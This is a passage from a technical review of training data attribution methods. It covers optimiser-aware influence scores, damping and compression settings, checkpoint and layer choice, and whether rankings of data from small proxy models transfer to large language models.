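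The optimiser may change which examples matter, so scores from an SGD run may not be valid for an Adam run even when they are computed with the right formula. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated data Shapley values, which average an example's effect over many subsets of the training data. They retrained the same network on the same data with SGD and with Adam (AdamW's predecessor), and the two sets of values had a Pearson correlation of 0.058. But noise from retraining would also lower this figure, and Lee and colleagues found correlations just as low between runs that used the same optimiser with different seeds. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from the optimiser.

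### Three sources of error

Deng and colleagues divide the error of an unrolling method into three kinds. *Configuration error* comes from a formula that doesn't match how the model was trained. Replaying the training log accounts for the recorded batches and learning rates, but the formula must be derived again for a different optimiser. *Algorithm error* comes from approximations in the method, mainly the assumption that a displacement changes later gradients in proportion to its size. *System error* comes from rounding and from hardware that doesn't repeat calculations exactly, and also affects the retrained models.

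For the MLP, most of the error that remained after correcting the optimiser was algorithm error; system error and other terms contributed little. The optimiser mismatch made up a larger share of the total error at low learning rates and near the end of the run, where the other errors were smaller.

A later test on GPT-2 also suggests that some error remains after the influence method accounts for the optimiser. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained on 512 sequences for one epoch (16 steps). AdamW-influence had a correlation of 0.845 with the measured effects, and MAGIC 0.833. MAGIC's derivatives are exact, so neither a mismatched optimiser nor an approximate Hessian can explain why its correlation was below 1. Keeping more gradient entries improved AdamW-influence on all three language models they tried, which shows that some of the error on large models comes from compression.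 This may partly explain Llama's low scores in the table, since Deng and colleagues kept only a small random selection of its gradient entries.

### Step size and steps remaining

A model with one parameter can illustrate how algorithm error grows. Let its training loss be $(\theta^2-1)^2/4$, which is lowest at −1 and 1 and has a small peak at 0. Suppose SGD has reached 0. The slope there is zero, so the recorded run stays there. At one step, the batch contains an example with a gradient of 1, which the rest of the batch cancels. Ignoring the example at that step would move the parameter to $\eta$, the learning rate.

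The curvature at the peak is −1, so SGD-influence multiplies the displacement by $1+\eta$ at every later step. The actual parameter moves down the slope and settles at 1.

| Learning rate | Later steps | Predicted displacement | Actual displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 4.53 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 400 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

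With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction is close after 10 steps but more than four times too large after 40. With a learning rate of 0.01, it is almost exact after 40 steps, partly because the model has trained less. After 400 steps at 0.01, the last row shows a noticeable error, though a much smaller one than after 40 steps at 0.1.

A parameter at a peak is an extreme case. If the loss curves upwards everywhere and the steps are small enough, displacements shrink and the errors stay limited. For such losses, Hara and colleagues proved an error bound that doesn't grow with the number of steps. For other losses, their bound grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even if the learning rate is set in inverse proportion to that square root.

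The measurements on neural networks follow this pattern. For both image classifiers, Deng and colleagues found larger errors in the predicted parameters at higher learning rates and for examples with more steps remaining. When they ranked only examples from the same batch, AdamW-influence was almost perfect near the end of the run at all three learning rates. For GPT-2, AdamW-influence became less accurate when they doubled the number of 256-token text blocks from 512 to 1,024, which doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$. Lee and colleagues' windows, which worked at 100 steps but failed at 400, fit the same explanation.

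A lower learning rate doesn't always help. For the CNN trained with SGD, the correlation of SGD-influence fell from 0.808 at a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ to about 0.6 at lower rates.

The prediction's accuracy also depends on how smooth the activation functions are. With smooth functions, Liu and Li found that halving a disturbance reduced the prediction's error to about a quarter. With ReLU units, which switch abruptly between on and off, this was true after one step, but after 12 steps halving the disturbance only roughly halved the error. By then, different units were active in the disturbed run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) instead changes the training procedure so that such predictions hold, which helps only people who control how the model is trained.

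### Estimating the error without retraining

Deng and colleagues also derived a *proxy* for the error, which needs only the recorded run. If $d_t$ is the predicted displacement at step $t$, the new error in parameter $i$ at that step is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\lVert d_t\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_{t,i}}}+\frac{(H_td_t)_i^2}{v_{t,i}}\right)$$

The first term comes from changes in the curvature of the loss, and the second from AdamW's averaging of squared gradients. Both depend on the square of the displacement, so examples with large predicted effects tend to have large errors. The displacement is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so lowering the rate reduces the error faster than it reduces the effect.

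Adding this up over the remaining steps gives an error estimate for each example and requires one extra Hessian-vector product per step. Deng and colleagues checked the estimate on all 4,992 images for the MLP and the CNN, at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$. The Spearman correlation between the estimated and measured errors in the parameters was between 0.83 and 0.89.

The proxy can therefore flag which scores are least trustworthy within a run, but it omits constant factors and can't show whether any score is accurate enough. It also ignores how later steps enlarge or shrink earlier errors. Some of the correlation between the proxy and the measured error may arise because both depend on the number of steps remaining. A large error in the parameters also doesn't always change the score, because the query's loss may not depend on the parameters that are wrong.

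### Looking a few steps ahead

These errors matter for data selection, where one can choose how far ahead to predict. *Offline selection* scores examples over a complete run, then trains a new model on the best ones. *Online selection* scores a batch of candidates during training by their predicted effect on a validation loss $K$ steps later, and immediately trains on the best ones. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's later effect but adds more error.

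In Deng and colleagues' experiments on the image classifiers and on Llama, online selection with AdamW-influence matched or beat the offline version each time. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama on instructions from the Tulu 3 dataset, keeping half of the candidates, and tested it on a separate set of questions. With a look-ahead of only two steps, online selection with AdamW-influence gave a test perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 1.886, compared with 1.957 for offline selection and 2.029 for online selection with SGD-influence. When they kept 80% of the candidates, the online and offline results were 1.933 and 1.939, a difference well within the variation between runs.

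They attribute the advantage of online selection to its shorter horizon. But offline selection also applies scores from one run to another, and scores for single examples can transfer poorly between runs. Their comparison of different values of $K$ avoids this problem because every version selects online. For the MLP, the best of the four values tested was 5 at a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, 10 at $10^{-3}$ and 25 at $10^{-4}$. One would expect this if algorithm error limits the useful horizon. The best value at $10^{-4}$ could be higher, since 25 was the longest horizon they tried.

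Their comparison has no baseline without data selection, but Liu and colleagues tested a simpler method against one. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B to summarise conversations and dropped half of each batch using gradient similarity, with no look-ahead. Scoring each layer separately gave a test perplexity of 5.11, compared with 6.31 for training on all the data.

So inaccurate scores can still be useful for selection. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) likewise concludes that SGD-based scores keep most of their practical value even though Adam-based ones are more faithful. The most accurate formula may not select the best data. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) trained language models with the optimiser Muon and found that scoring the data as if for AdamW worked better than scoring it for Muon. They attribute this to Muon's formula giving the candidates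 more similar scores, which leaves less to gain from choosing between them.

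## Settings of the attribution method itself

Even with the right formula for the optimiser, most attribution methods still require the user to choose how much damping to add, how far to compress the gradients, and which checkpoint and layers to take them from. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that benchmark studies have mostly copied these settings from the papers that introduced the methods. Wang, Deng and colleagues tested how much accuracy depends on the settings and found that good values often don't carry over to another dataset and network.

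### How damping changes a ranking

Damping has most effect in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose a model has two parameters, and its Hessian has a curvature of 1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. The query's gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 0.1). With damping $\lambda$, their influence scores, up to a common factor, are

$$A:\ \frac{1}{1+\lambda}\qquad\qquad B:\ \frac{0.01}{0.001+\lambda}$$

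| Damping | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 9.09 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.10 |

Damping of 0.01 lowers A's score by 1% but divides B's by 11, so A overtakes B.

Which ranking is better depends on how accurate the estimate of the small curvature is. If the second direction is that flat, B can move the parameters a long way along it, and the undamped ranking is right. But small curvatures are hard to estimate. An estimate of 0.0005 instead of 0.001 would double B's undamped score to 20, but would raise its score with damping of 0.01 only from 0.91 to 0.95.

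The flat directions contain useful information. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) computed scores for MNIST and FashionMNIST with damping of only 0.0001, then recomputed them from the high-curvature directions alone. The LDS was much lower without the flat directions, so heavy damping can also make the scores worse.

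Some methods add damping that the user didn't set. Koh and Liang's random approximation approaches the answer through many small corrections instead of inverting the Hessian. Stopping after $J$ corrections with step size $\alpha$ has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. In the two-parameter example, stopping after 100 corrections with step size 0.5 adds about 0.02. Even with the damping set to zero, this cuts B's score from 10 to about 0.5 and puts A ahead.

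The step size is hard to choose. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that the LDS was very sensitive to it, and the best value ranged from 0.01 on CIFAR-10 to 1 on MNIST. Their method, ASTRA, rescales each correction using an approximation of the Hessian that takes little compute, so that flat directions converge sooner. With ASTRA, a step size of 0.01 worked on all four datasets in that comparison, usually in fewer than 200 steps. For a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, ASTRA's scores, averaged over several models, reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for influence functions that used the Hessian approximation alone.

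Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead set the damping equal to the weight decay used in training. The damped Hessian then describes the curvature of the loss that training minimised, including the weight-decay penalty. When they used an approximate Hessian, they also ignored directions with curvature below a threshold, which avoids dividing by tiny numbers but adds another setting.

### Sensitivity in three settings

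Wang and colleagues tested TracIn, TRAK, three ways of computing the influence function, and LoGra, which compresses the gradients of each layer separately. They used a fully connected network trained on MNIST, a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-2 (two classes from CIFAR-10), and GPT-2 trained on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They varied one or two settings at a time, kept the others at their defaults, and measured the LDS with 50 retrained models.

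Most of the methods were sensitive to at least one setting. The clearest case was the influence function computed with conjugate gradients, another step-by-step way to avoid computing the inverse. Raising its damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS. The default damping values, taken from earlier work, ranged from none for TRAK to 0.01 for conjugate gradients.

Damping doesn't always matter this much. Heo and colleagues varied it from 0.005 to 0.1 in their tests of group removal on MNIST and FashionMNIST. The accuracy of their own method barely changed, and plain sums of influence scores were only somewhat less stable. But they didn't test values below 0.005, which make up most of the range over which Wang and colleagues saw the threefold rise.

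Tuning an attribution method is harder than tuning an ordinary machine learning model because computing the LDS requires retrained models, not just a check of accuracy on held-out data. The same retrained models can be used to test every damping value, so once they exist, trying more values takes little extra compute. But each new dataset, network or training procedure needs a new set of retrained models. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-2 to measure the effects for one experiment.

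### Damping and compression together

The random projections in TRAK and LoGra replace millions of gradient entries with a few hundred or thousand random combinations of them. This can change a ranking in the same way damping does. In the two-parameter example, if we compress each gradient to the sum of its two entries, the query becomes 1.1, A becomes 1, B becomes 0.1, and the curvature becomes 1.001. Without damping, A now scores 1.10 and B scores 0.11, because the compression has mixed B's flat direction with the steep one.

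Park and colleagues found that less compression improved TRAK's scores only up to a point. As they kept more dimensions on CIFAR-2, the LDS rose and then fell. They guessed that strong compression also acts as regularisation, and that this benefit disappears as the number of dimensions grows.

The results of Wang and colleagues support that guess. TRAK uses no damping by default, and with 8,192 dimensions it did poorly when damping was low, because a larger compressed matrix is closer to having no inverse. A matrix built from the gradients of 5,000 training examples has at most 5,000 independent directions, so an 8,192-dimensional version of it can't be inverted without damping. With well-chosen damping, keeping more dimensions improved the LDS. Someone who tuned the number of dimensions with damping at zero would therefore compress too much.

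Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, worked out how many dimensions the scores need. Without damping, compression preserves all the scores only if it keeps at least as many dimensions as the curvature matrix has independent directions, which in a large network is typically about the number of training examples. With damping, the requirement depends on the *effective dimension*

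$$d_\lambda=\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}$$

where $\mu_j$ are the eigenvalues of the curvature matrix. A direction counts almost fully if its curvature is well above the damping and hardly at all if it is well below. The two-parameter example has an effective dimension of 2 without damping but only 1.08 with damping of 0.01.

In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-2, keeping between 10 and 100 times the effective dimension was enough. The suggested procedure is to find the damping with the best LDS using very little compression, then compress to 10 to 100 times the effective dimension. More damping always makes compression safer, but the LDS was usually highest at an intermediate value, so scores that survive compression well can still be poor. Finding the best damping also still requires retrained models.

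### Choosing damping without retraining

Wang and colleagues developed a rule for choosing damping from the trained model alone. It uses the matrix $F$, the average over training examples of each gradient multiplied by its own transpose, which is a common substitute for the Hessian. Let $g$ be the gradient of the model's output on a query, and define

$$t_k=g^\top(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}}$$

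The indicator $\xi$ lies between 0 and 1 and approaches 1 when damping is much larger than every curvature. The rule is to average $\xi$ over a set of queries for each of several damping values and pick the value whose average is closest to 0.5.

If we use the two-parameter example's Hessian as $F$, the indicator is 0.11 at a damping of 0.0001, 0.10 at 0.001, 0.37 at 0.01 and 0.99 at 0.1. The rule would pick 0.01, the value at which A overtakes B.

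The derivation replaces the Spearman correlation in the LDS with the Pearson correlation, which can be differentiated with respect to damping. Wang and colleagues proved that more damping improves this correlation whenever $\xi$ is smaller than a second quantity, which measures how well the gradients agree with the examples' real effects. Calculating that quantity would require retraining, so the rule in effect assumes it is about 0.5. They have no proof that 0.5 is right, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, because $\xi$ rises steeply in that range.

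They also proved that a little damping is better than none if queries resemble the training data, the smallest curvatures are close to zero, and the undamped scores at least point in the right direction. They acknowledge that these conditions don't always strictly hold. The rule also relies on the LDS having a single peak as damping increases, which they observed in experiments.

They tested the rule on six combinations of model and compression: two with logistic regression on MNIST, two with a fully connected network on MNIST, one with a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and one with a transformer that generates piano music. For both TRAK and an influence function based on $F$, the chosen damping generally gave a much higher LDS than no damping, often close to the best possible. They also tried setting the damping at a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues of $F$, which is simpler, but no single percentile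 worked well in every setting.

This result is useful to anyone who can't retrain, but the six tests don't include a language model trained on text. A query unlike anything in the training data would also break one of the assumptions. The rule only chooses damping, so the other settings still need a separate justification.

### Which checkpoint to use

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the choice of checkpoint was among the settings that most affected results for most methods. Gradients from epoch 5 gave the best LDS on MNIST but poor results on CIFAR-2. Park and colleagues had found that TRAK did better with later checkpoints on CIFAR-10, where its LDS rose from 0.100 with models trained for one epoch to 0.308 with models trained for 25.

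Wang and colleagues do not determine why further training can make the scores worse. One possibility is that a network soon fits nearly every MNIST image, and influence scores underestimate the effect of examples that the network already fits closely. A network takes longer to fit CIFAR images.

Another possibility is that an example's influence really does change during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants and later to tell mammals from birds. Training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow" in the first stage but hurt in the second. They found a similar pattern when they retrained the network without "dog" and compared the losses throughout training. Leaving an example out briefly had the largest effect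 when its estimated influence peaked. Scores from an early checkpoint can therefore be accurate for that stage but have the wrong sign for the finished model.

Averaging over checkpoints makes the result depend less on any one of them. Park and colleagues combined 100 checkpoints from only five training runs and got an LDS of 0.329, not far below the 0.355 from 100 separate runs.

### Which layers of a language model to use

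Computing gradients for every layer of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many people use only the last layer. In *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022) recommended using the first layer instead, which stores a list of numbers (an embedding) for each word. They argued that training examples pull the last layer's parameters in conflicting directions. Most examples then get large scores from that layer, even though their pulls largely cancel and the parameters hardly move.

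In one study, researchers retrained a small convolutional network that sorted news articles by topic after deleting the highest-scored articles for each query. The model's output for the correct topic fell by an average of 0.077 with first-layer scores and 0.016 with last-layer scores. Their embedding-based version of TracIn also outperformed last-layer methods by a factor of 4 to 10 on three tasks with transformers. They noted that their explanation for these results might not hold for models that generate text.

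Vitel and Chhabra (2025) tested this advice in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, using four language models with 355 million to 7 billion parameters. They flipped 20% of the labels in eight language-understanding tasks, fine-tuned each model, and scored the training examples using one group of layers at a time. They then removed the lowest-scored 30% and retrained, with ten random seeds. The table shows, for the smallest and largest models, how often each group of layers led to better accuracy than the others. DataInf is a fast approximation of the influence function, which required too much computation to run on the embeddings.

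| Layers | RoBERTa-Large, TracIn | RoBERTa-Large, DataInf | Mistral 7B, TracIn | Mistral 7B, DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 0.54 | – | 0.50 | – |
| First quarter of attention layers | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Output layer | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

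The older advice held for TracIn on RoBERTa, the smallest model, but failed when either the method or the model changed. DataInf worked best on RoBERTa's last attention layers and on the second quarter of Mistral's layers. Vitel and Chhabra recommend middle attention layers, but the table supports this only loosely, since TracIn did best on the first quarter of Mistral's layers. Cancellation was not useful for choosing layers, because its correlation with accuracy after retraining was between −0.3 and 0.3 for every group of layers.

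The way scores were combined also affected the ranking of methods and layers. Vitel and Chhabra normally averaged scores over validation examples and layers, but they also tried a vote in which each validation example nominates the training examples with the lowest scores. On Mistral, voting moved TracIn on the output layer from twelfth place to joint first in the overall ranking of methods, layers and ways of combining scores. Choosing the layer first and the way of combining scores afterwards could therefore miss the best pair of settings, much as with compression and damping.

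For Llama-3.2 1B, averaging scores over a group of layers did no better than removing 30% of the examples at random, whichever group was used.

Vitel and Chhabra also looked for a test that needs less compute than retraining, and measured what share of the flipped labels fell in the lowest-scored 30%. For DataInf, this share had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with final accuracy when they averaged the scores. With voting, the correlation was 0.9 on Mistral and 0.8 on RoBERTa, but 0.6 on Llama. Anyone with labelled data could flip some labels and choose the settings that find them best, but those settings may not be good at ranking correctly labelled examples.

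## From small models to large ones

Calculating influence scores can take far more computation than training the model, because the pool of candidate data is usually much larger than the training set. Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much computation TRAK scores would take for a pool of 80 million passages. A language model with 125 million parameters trains on only 1.3 million of them, and scoring the whole pool takes about 210 times as much computation as the training. Scoring the pool with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 64 times as much computation as scoring it with the smaller model.

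Many people compute influence scores on a small proxy model and apply them to a large one, which assumes that the scores transfer between the two. Others skip influence scores, train a proxy on each candidate dataset and choose the dataset that gives the best proxy. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (2026) states the assumption behind this approach, which is that a data mixture that does relatively well for a small model should also do relatively well for a larger one.

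### Ten datasets and a range of model sizes

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption by training language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten different datasets. Six were samples from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The other four came from methods for selecting web text, including one that they ran in reverse to pick the most harmful passages. They measured every model's loss on six tests, then checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest model.

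Each model trained on a number of tokens proportional to its size. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grew roughly with the square of model size. A proxy with 57 million parameters was 13 times smaller than the largest model and took 175 times less computation to train, but its losses generally correlated highly with the large model's.

The correlations were consistently high on four of the six tests and weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test question answering. The correlations on those two were weakest for the 40-million-parameter proxy, which used 1/370 as much training computation as the largest model.

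A small model can be a useful proxy even when it answers questions poorly, so poor accuracy doesn't necessarily explain the weaker results. On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, some proxies did no better than random guessing, but their losses still correlated highly with the large model's. Better training data can make a small model give the right answer a little more probability without making it the top choice, which lowers the loss but leaves accuracy unchanged.

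Averages over a whole test can also hide disagreement about individual questions. For the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions, the proxy's loss tracked the large model's loss across datasets. The agreement was weaker for individual SQuAD questions.

This is good evidence that data affects small and large models in similar ways, but the comparison was easy. The ten datasets were very different from each other, and a few extreme ones can produce a high correlation even if the proxy's predictions for the rest are wrong. People who build language models often have to choose between datasets that share most of their text, which is a harder comparison.

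### Attribution with smaller image classifiers

Khaddaj and colleagues tested whether influence scores transfer between image classifiers of different widths. On ImageNet, using a proxy 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the LDS fell sharply only when the proxy was more than 1,000 times smaller.

Even a rank correlation of 0.21 is low, because it means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in the measured ranks. Khaddaj and colleagues blame the limits of current attribution methods and the randomness of training. Randomness alone can keep the correlation low. If three quarters of the variation between retrained models were noise, even perfect predictions would have a correlation of only 0.5.

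Similar LDS values also don't guarantee that the proxy and the large model agree about the data. Suppose two sets of predictions have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the measured outputs. Their correlation with each other must be at least

$$ab-\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.95, the two sets of predictions must have a correlation of at least 0.8. If $a$ is 0.21 and $b$ is 0.19, the correlation could be anything from −0.92 to almost 1, so two weak predictors can do equally well for quite different reasons.

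There is some direct evidence of agreement. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the most helpful and most harmful images overlapped considerably between model sizes for the queries they inspected. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter language models from the same family shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples, compared with 2.5% expected by chance.

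The design of the ImageNet test also helped the scores transfer. Khaddaj and colleagues averaged TRAK over eight models of each width and several checkpoints of each model, which removes much of what is specific to one training run. They acknowledge that a more accurate attribution method might show a different trade-off between proxy size and LDS. A method that captured effects specific to the large model could lose more accuracy when computed on a proxy.

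### Choosing data for a larger language model

For data selection, Khaddaj and colleagues used DsDm, the method that picks training data by its TRAK scores. They scored the pool of 80 million passages with proxies of 125, 350 and 760 million parameters. They then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the passages that scored best with each proxy for SQuAD or for LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a story. With every proxy, the model did much better than one trained on randomly selected passages. The gain began to shrink only when the proxy was trained with about a quarter of the large model's computation.

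That figure overstates the saving because it leaves out the computation needed to score the pool. By their own estimates, training the 350-million-parameter proxy takes 4.4 times less computation than training the large model, but only 2.2 times less once scoring is included. The smallest proxy takes 34 times less to train and about 6 times less in total.

The selection experiment is more useful evidence for choosing training data than the LDS on ImageNet, because it measures the result of the choice. But selection can tolerate many mistakes. The large model trained on about 7.5 million passages, and the scores were averages over thousands of test examples, so no single passage or test example mattered much.

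### How the learning rate changes the ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a problem that can arise even when the model size stays the same. They write that AI companies commonly split the work between two teams. A data team trains proxies on several *data recipes* (ways of choosing, filtering and mixing the training data), using the same training settings each time for a fair comparison. Another team then trains the large model on the winning recipe and tunes the settings for that data. The proxies may therefore favour a recipe that suits the fixed settings over one that would be better after tuning.

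One experiment compared 125-million-parameter GPT-2 models trained on the web dataset DCLM with ones trained on a version that had stricter limits on repetitive text. It used two similar learning rates, both close to the best for this model, and three random seeds. The original DCLM gave a lower loss and better benchmark results at the lower rate, but the stricter version did better at the higher one.

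A single step of gradient descent is enough to explain how this can happen. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss on a dataset, $g_{\text{val}}$ the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ the Hessian of the validation loss. With learning rate $\eta$, one step lowers the validation loss by approximately

$$\eta\,a-\tfrac12\eta^2\,b,\qquad a=g_{\text{val}}^\top g,\qquad b=g^\top Hg$$

The *alignment* $a$ is large if training on the dataset moves the parameters in a direction that lowers the validation loss. The *curvature* $b$ is large if the validation loss bends sharply in that direction, so a big step overshoots.

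In a hypothetical example, dataset A has an alignment of 1 and a curvature of 10, and dataset B has an alignment of 0.8 and a curvature of 4.

| Learning rate | Fall in loss with A | Fall in loss with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0095 | 0.0078 |
| 0.05 | 0.0375 | 0.0350 |
| 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0600 |
| 0.2 | 0.0000 | 0.0800 |

A is better at low rates because it has the higher alignment. B overtakes it at a rate of about 0.067, where the difference in curvature cancels the difference in alignment. In general, the alignments decide the ranking only if the learning rate is well below

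$$\frac{2\,|a_A-a_B|}{|b_A-b_B|}$$

so two datasets with nearly equal alignments may need a very low rate.

### Training proxies at a low learning rate

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose training the proxies at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, or about $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ for language models. Such low rates would train a finished model poorly, but the proxies only have to rank the recipes correctly. The rate still can't be too low, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds away changes smaller than about $10^{-7}$ to a parameter near 1.

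Alignment also seems to change little with model size. Wang and colleagues summed it over the first 2,000 training steps for each recipe, much as TracIn sums gradient products for single examples. At low learning rates, the sums for a small GPT-2 and a large one correlated at above 0.98.

The one-step argument explains why rankings flip, but not why the ranking at a low learning rate should match the one after tuning. In the table, A wins at every low rate, but B wins by 0.08 to 0.05 if we tune the rate for each dataset. Wang and colleagues prove a result of this kind for *random-feature networks*, which have a fixed random first layer and a trained second layer. If such a network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, its ranking of two datasets will very probably match that of an infinitely wide network. Language models don't satisfy the assumptions of the proof, so the evidence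 for the remedy is mostly experimental.

The main experiment compared 23 recipes:

- Ten changed the mix of sources in the Pile, a large collection of text.
- Three were well-known web datasets: C4, DCLM and RefinedWeb.
- Six mixed higher-quality and lower-quality web text in different proportions.
- Four were versions of DCLM with stricter limits on repetition.

Wang and colleagues ranked the recipes with three proxies of 70 to 125 million parameters. They then trained GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, on every recipe and tuned its learning rate, batch size and weight decay separately for each. The Spearman correlation between the small-model and large-model rankings was below 0.75 at the proxies' usual learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three proxies when their rates were below $10^{-4}$. They found similar improvements when the large model was Pythia-1B, which comes from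 a different family than two of the proxies.

Someone who used the usual learning rate and took only the proxy's top few recipes could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best recipe's. At low learning rates, the gap was close to zero and the rankings varied less between random seeds.

This test is convincing because each large model used the training settings that suited its data. However, it covers only models with up to about a billion parameters that saw each piece of text once.

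The low correlations at ordinary learning rates are compatible with the high ones found by Khaddaj and colleagues, who varied model size but didn't study training settings. Wang and colleagues compared proxies at fixed settings with large models at tuned ones. Their recipes were also harder to tell apart. Six were the Pile with one source removed, and a modest error could reverse the order of two such recipes without reversing datasets as different as Wikipedia and computer code. Together, the experiments suggest that a change in model size usually disrupts a ranking of datasets less than a badly chosen learning rate does.

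*DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 datasets using models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters and found that results on some tasks, such as the social reasoning test SocialIQA, were hard to predict from small models of any size. For the same amount of computation, fitting trends across several small sizes was no more accurate than ranking the datasets at one size. Wang and colleagues caution that *DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset, so its conclusions may depend on those settings.

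### When the best data depend on model size

Some effects of data change with model size, and a lower learning rate may not prevent this. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) reports that the best mixture for a larger model contains more knowledge-rich text and less maths and code.

The clearest examples of rankings that change with model size come from repeated data. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 passes through a set of Wikipedia text than after 24, but 24 passes were better for a model with 80 million parameters. More precise measurements on the smaller model wouldn't have revealed this change.

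Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, found a larger shift. They mixed WikiText, a 117-million-token set of good Wikipedia articles, with ordinary web text and trained models on 3.7 billion tokens in total. The best number of passes through WikiText was about 24 for a model with 30 million parameters but only about 5 for one with 1.17 billion, so the best mixture was about three quarters WikiText for the small model and 15% for the large one. Tuning the mixture on the small model would give the large one about five times the best amount of WikiText.

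A proxy the same size as the final model can also mispredict the best mixture if it trains for a shorter time. When Zhou and colleagues trained the 1.17-billion-parameter model on a sixteenth of the tokens, the best mixture was WikiText alone. A run that short goes through WikiText only twice, so repetition does little harm. They corrected this by also cutting WikiText to a sixteenth of its size, so that the short run repeated it as often as the full run would. The error in the predicted share of web text fell from 0.85 to 0.10.

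The correction raised the prediction error for the 30-million-parameter model from 0.25 to 0.55. Zhou and colleagues think the reduced WikiText contained too little distinct text for a model that needs many passes over the data. They ran most configurations only once, but these differences are much larger than the variation they saw when they repeated a few runs with new seeds.

Mixtures can also carry over between larger models. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen with an 8-billion-parameter model also worked well for a 16-billion-parameter one, beating a hand-tuned mixture. But the larger model was only twice the size, and beating one baseline doesn't show that the mixture was the best available. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that experiments on proxies alone can't settle whether a result holds at a larger scale. That requires training at least a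 few larger models.

### Why whole datasets are easier than single examples

Most of the good evidence for transfer is about whole datasets or selections of millions of passages. Transfer is harder for single examples, since their rankings in the arithmetic experiment barely agreed even between two runs of the same small model.

Averaging can explain much of the difference, as it did for the kinds of data in that experiment. The formula for averaging scores over several runs also applies to averaging over several examples, if part of each example's effect is shared by all examples of its kind in every model and the rest is unrelated between examples and between models. If scores for single examples correlate at 0.04 between a small and a large model, averages over 100 examples of each kind correlate at 0.8, and averages over 1,000 correlate at 0.98. Training a proxy on a whole dataset does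 this averaging automatically and also includes the interactions between examples that sums of influence scores leave out.

Khaddaj and colleagues found high correlations for whole datasets but an LDS of only about 0.2 for sums of individual scores, which fits this explanation. However, errors in TRAK and noise in the retrained models also lower the LDS, so the comparison is imperfect.

Averaging removes only the differences that vary from example to example. If every passage of WikiText becomes less useful to a larger model after the fifth pass, adding more passages to the average won't correct the proxy's prediction. Someone who wants to know which document led a large model to a particular answer can't average over thousands of documents, so the success of proxies at choosing datasets is weak evidence that they can identify that document.

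## Changing influential examples in language model fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general language model into an assistant or a specialist, uses far less data than the original training. This makes it practical to delete or edit the examples with extreme influence scores, repeat the fine-tuning, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the scores predicted.

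### A test against representation similarity

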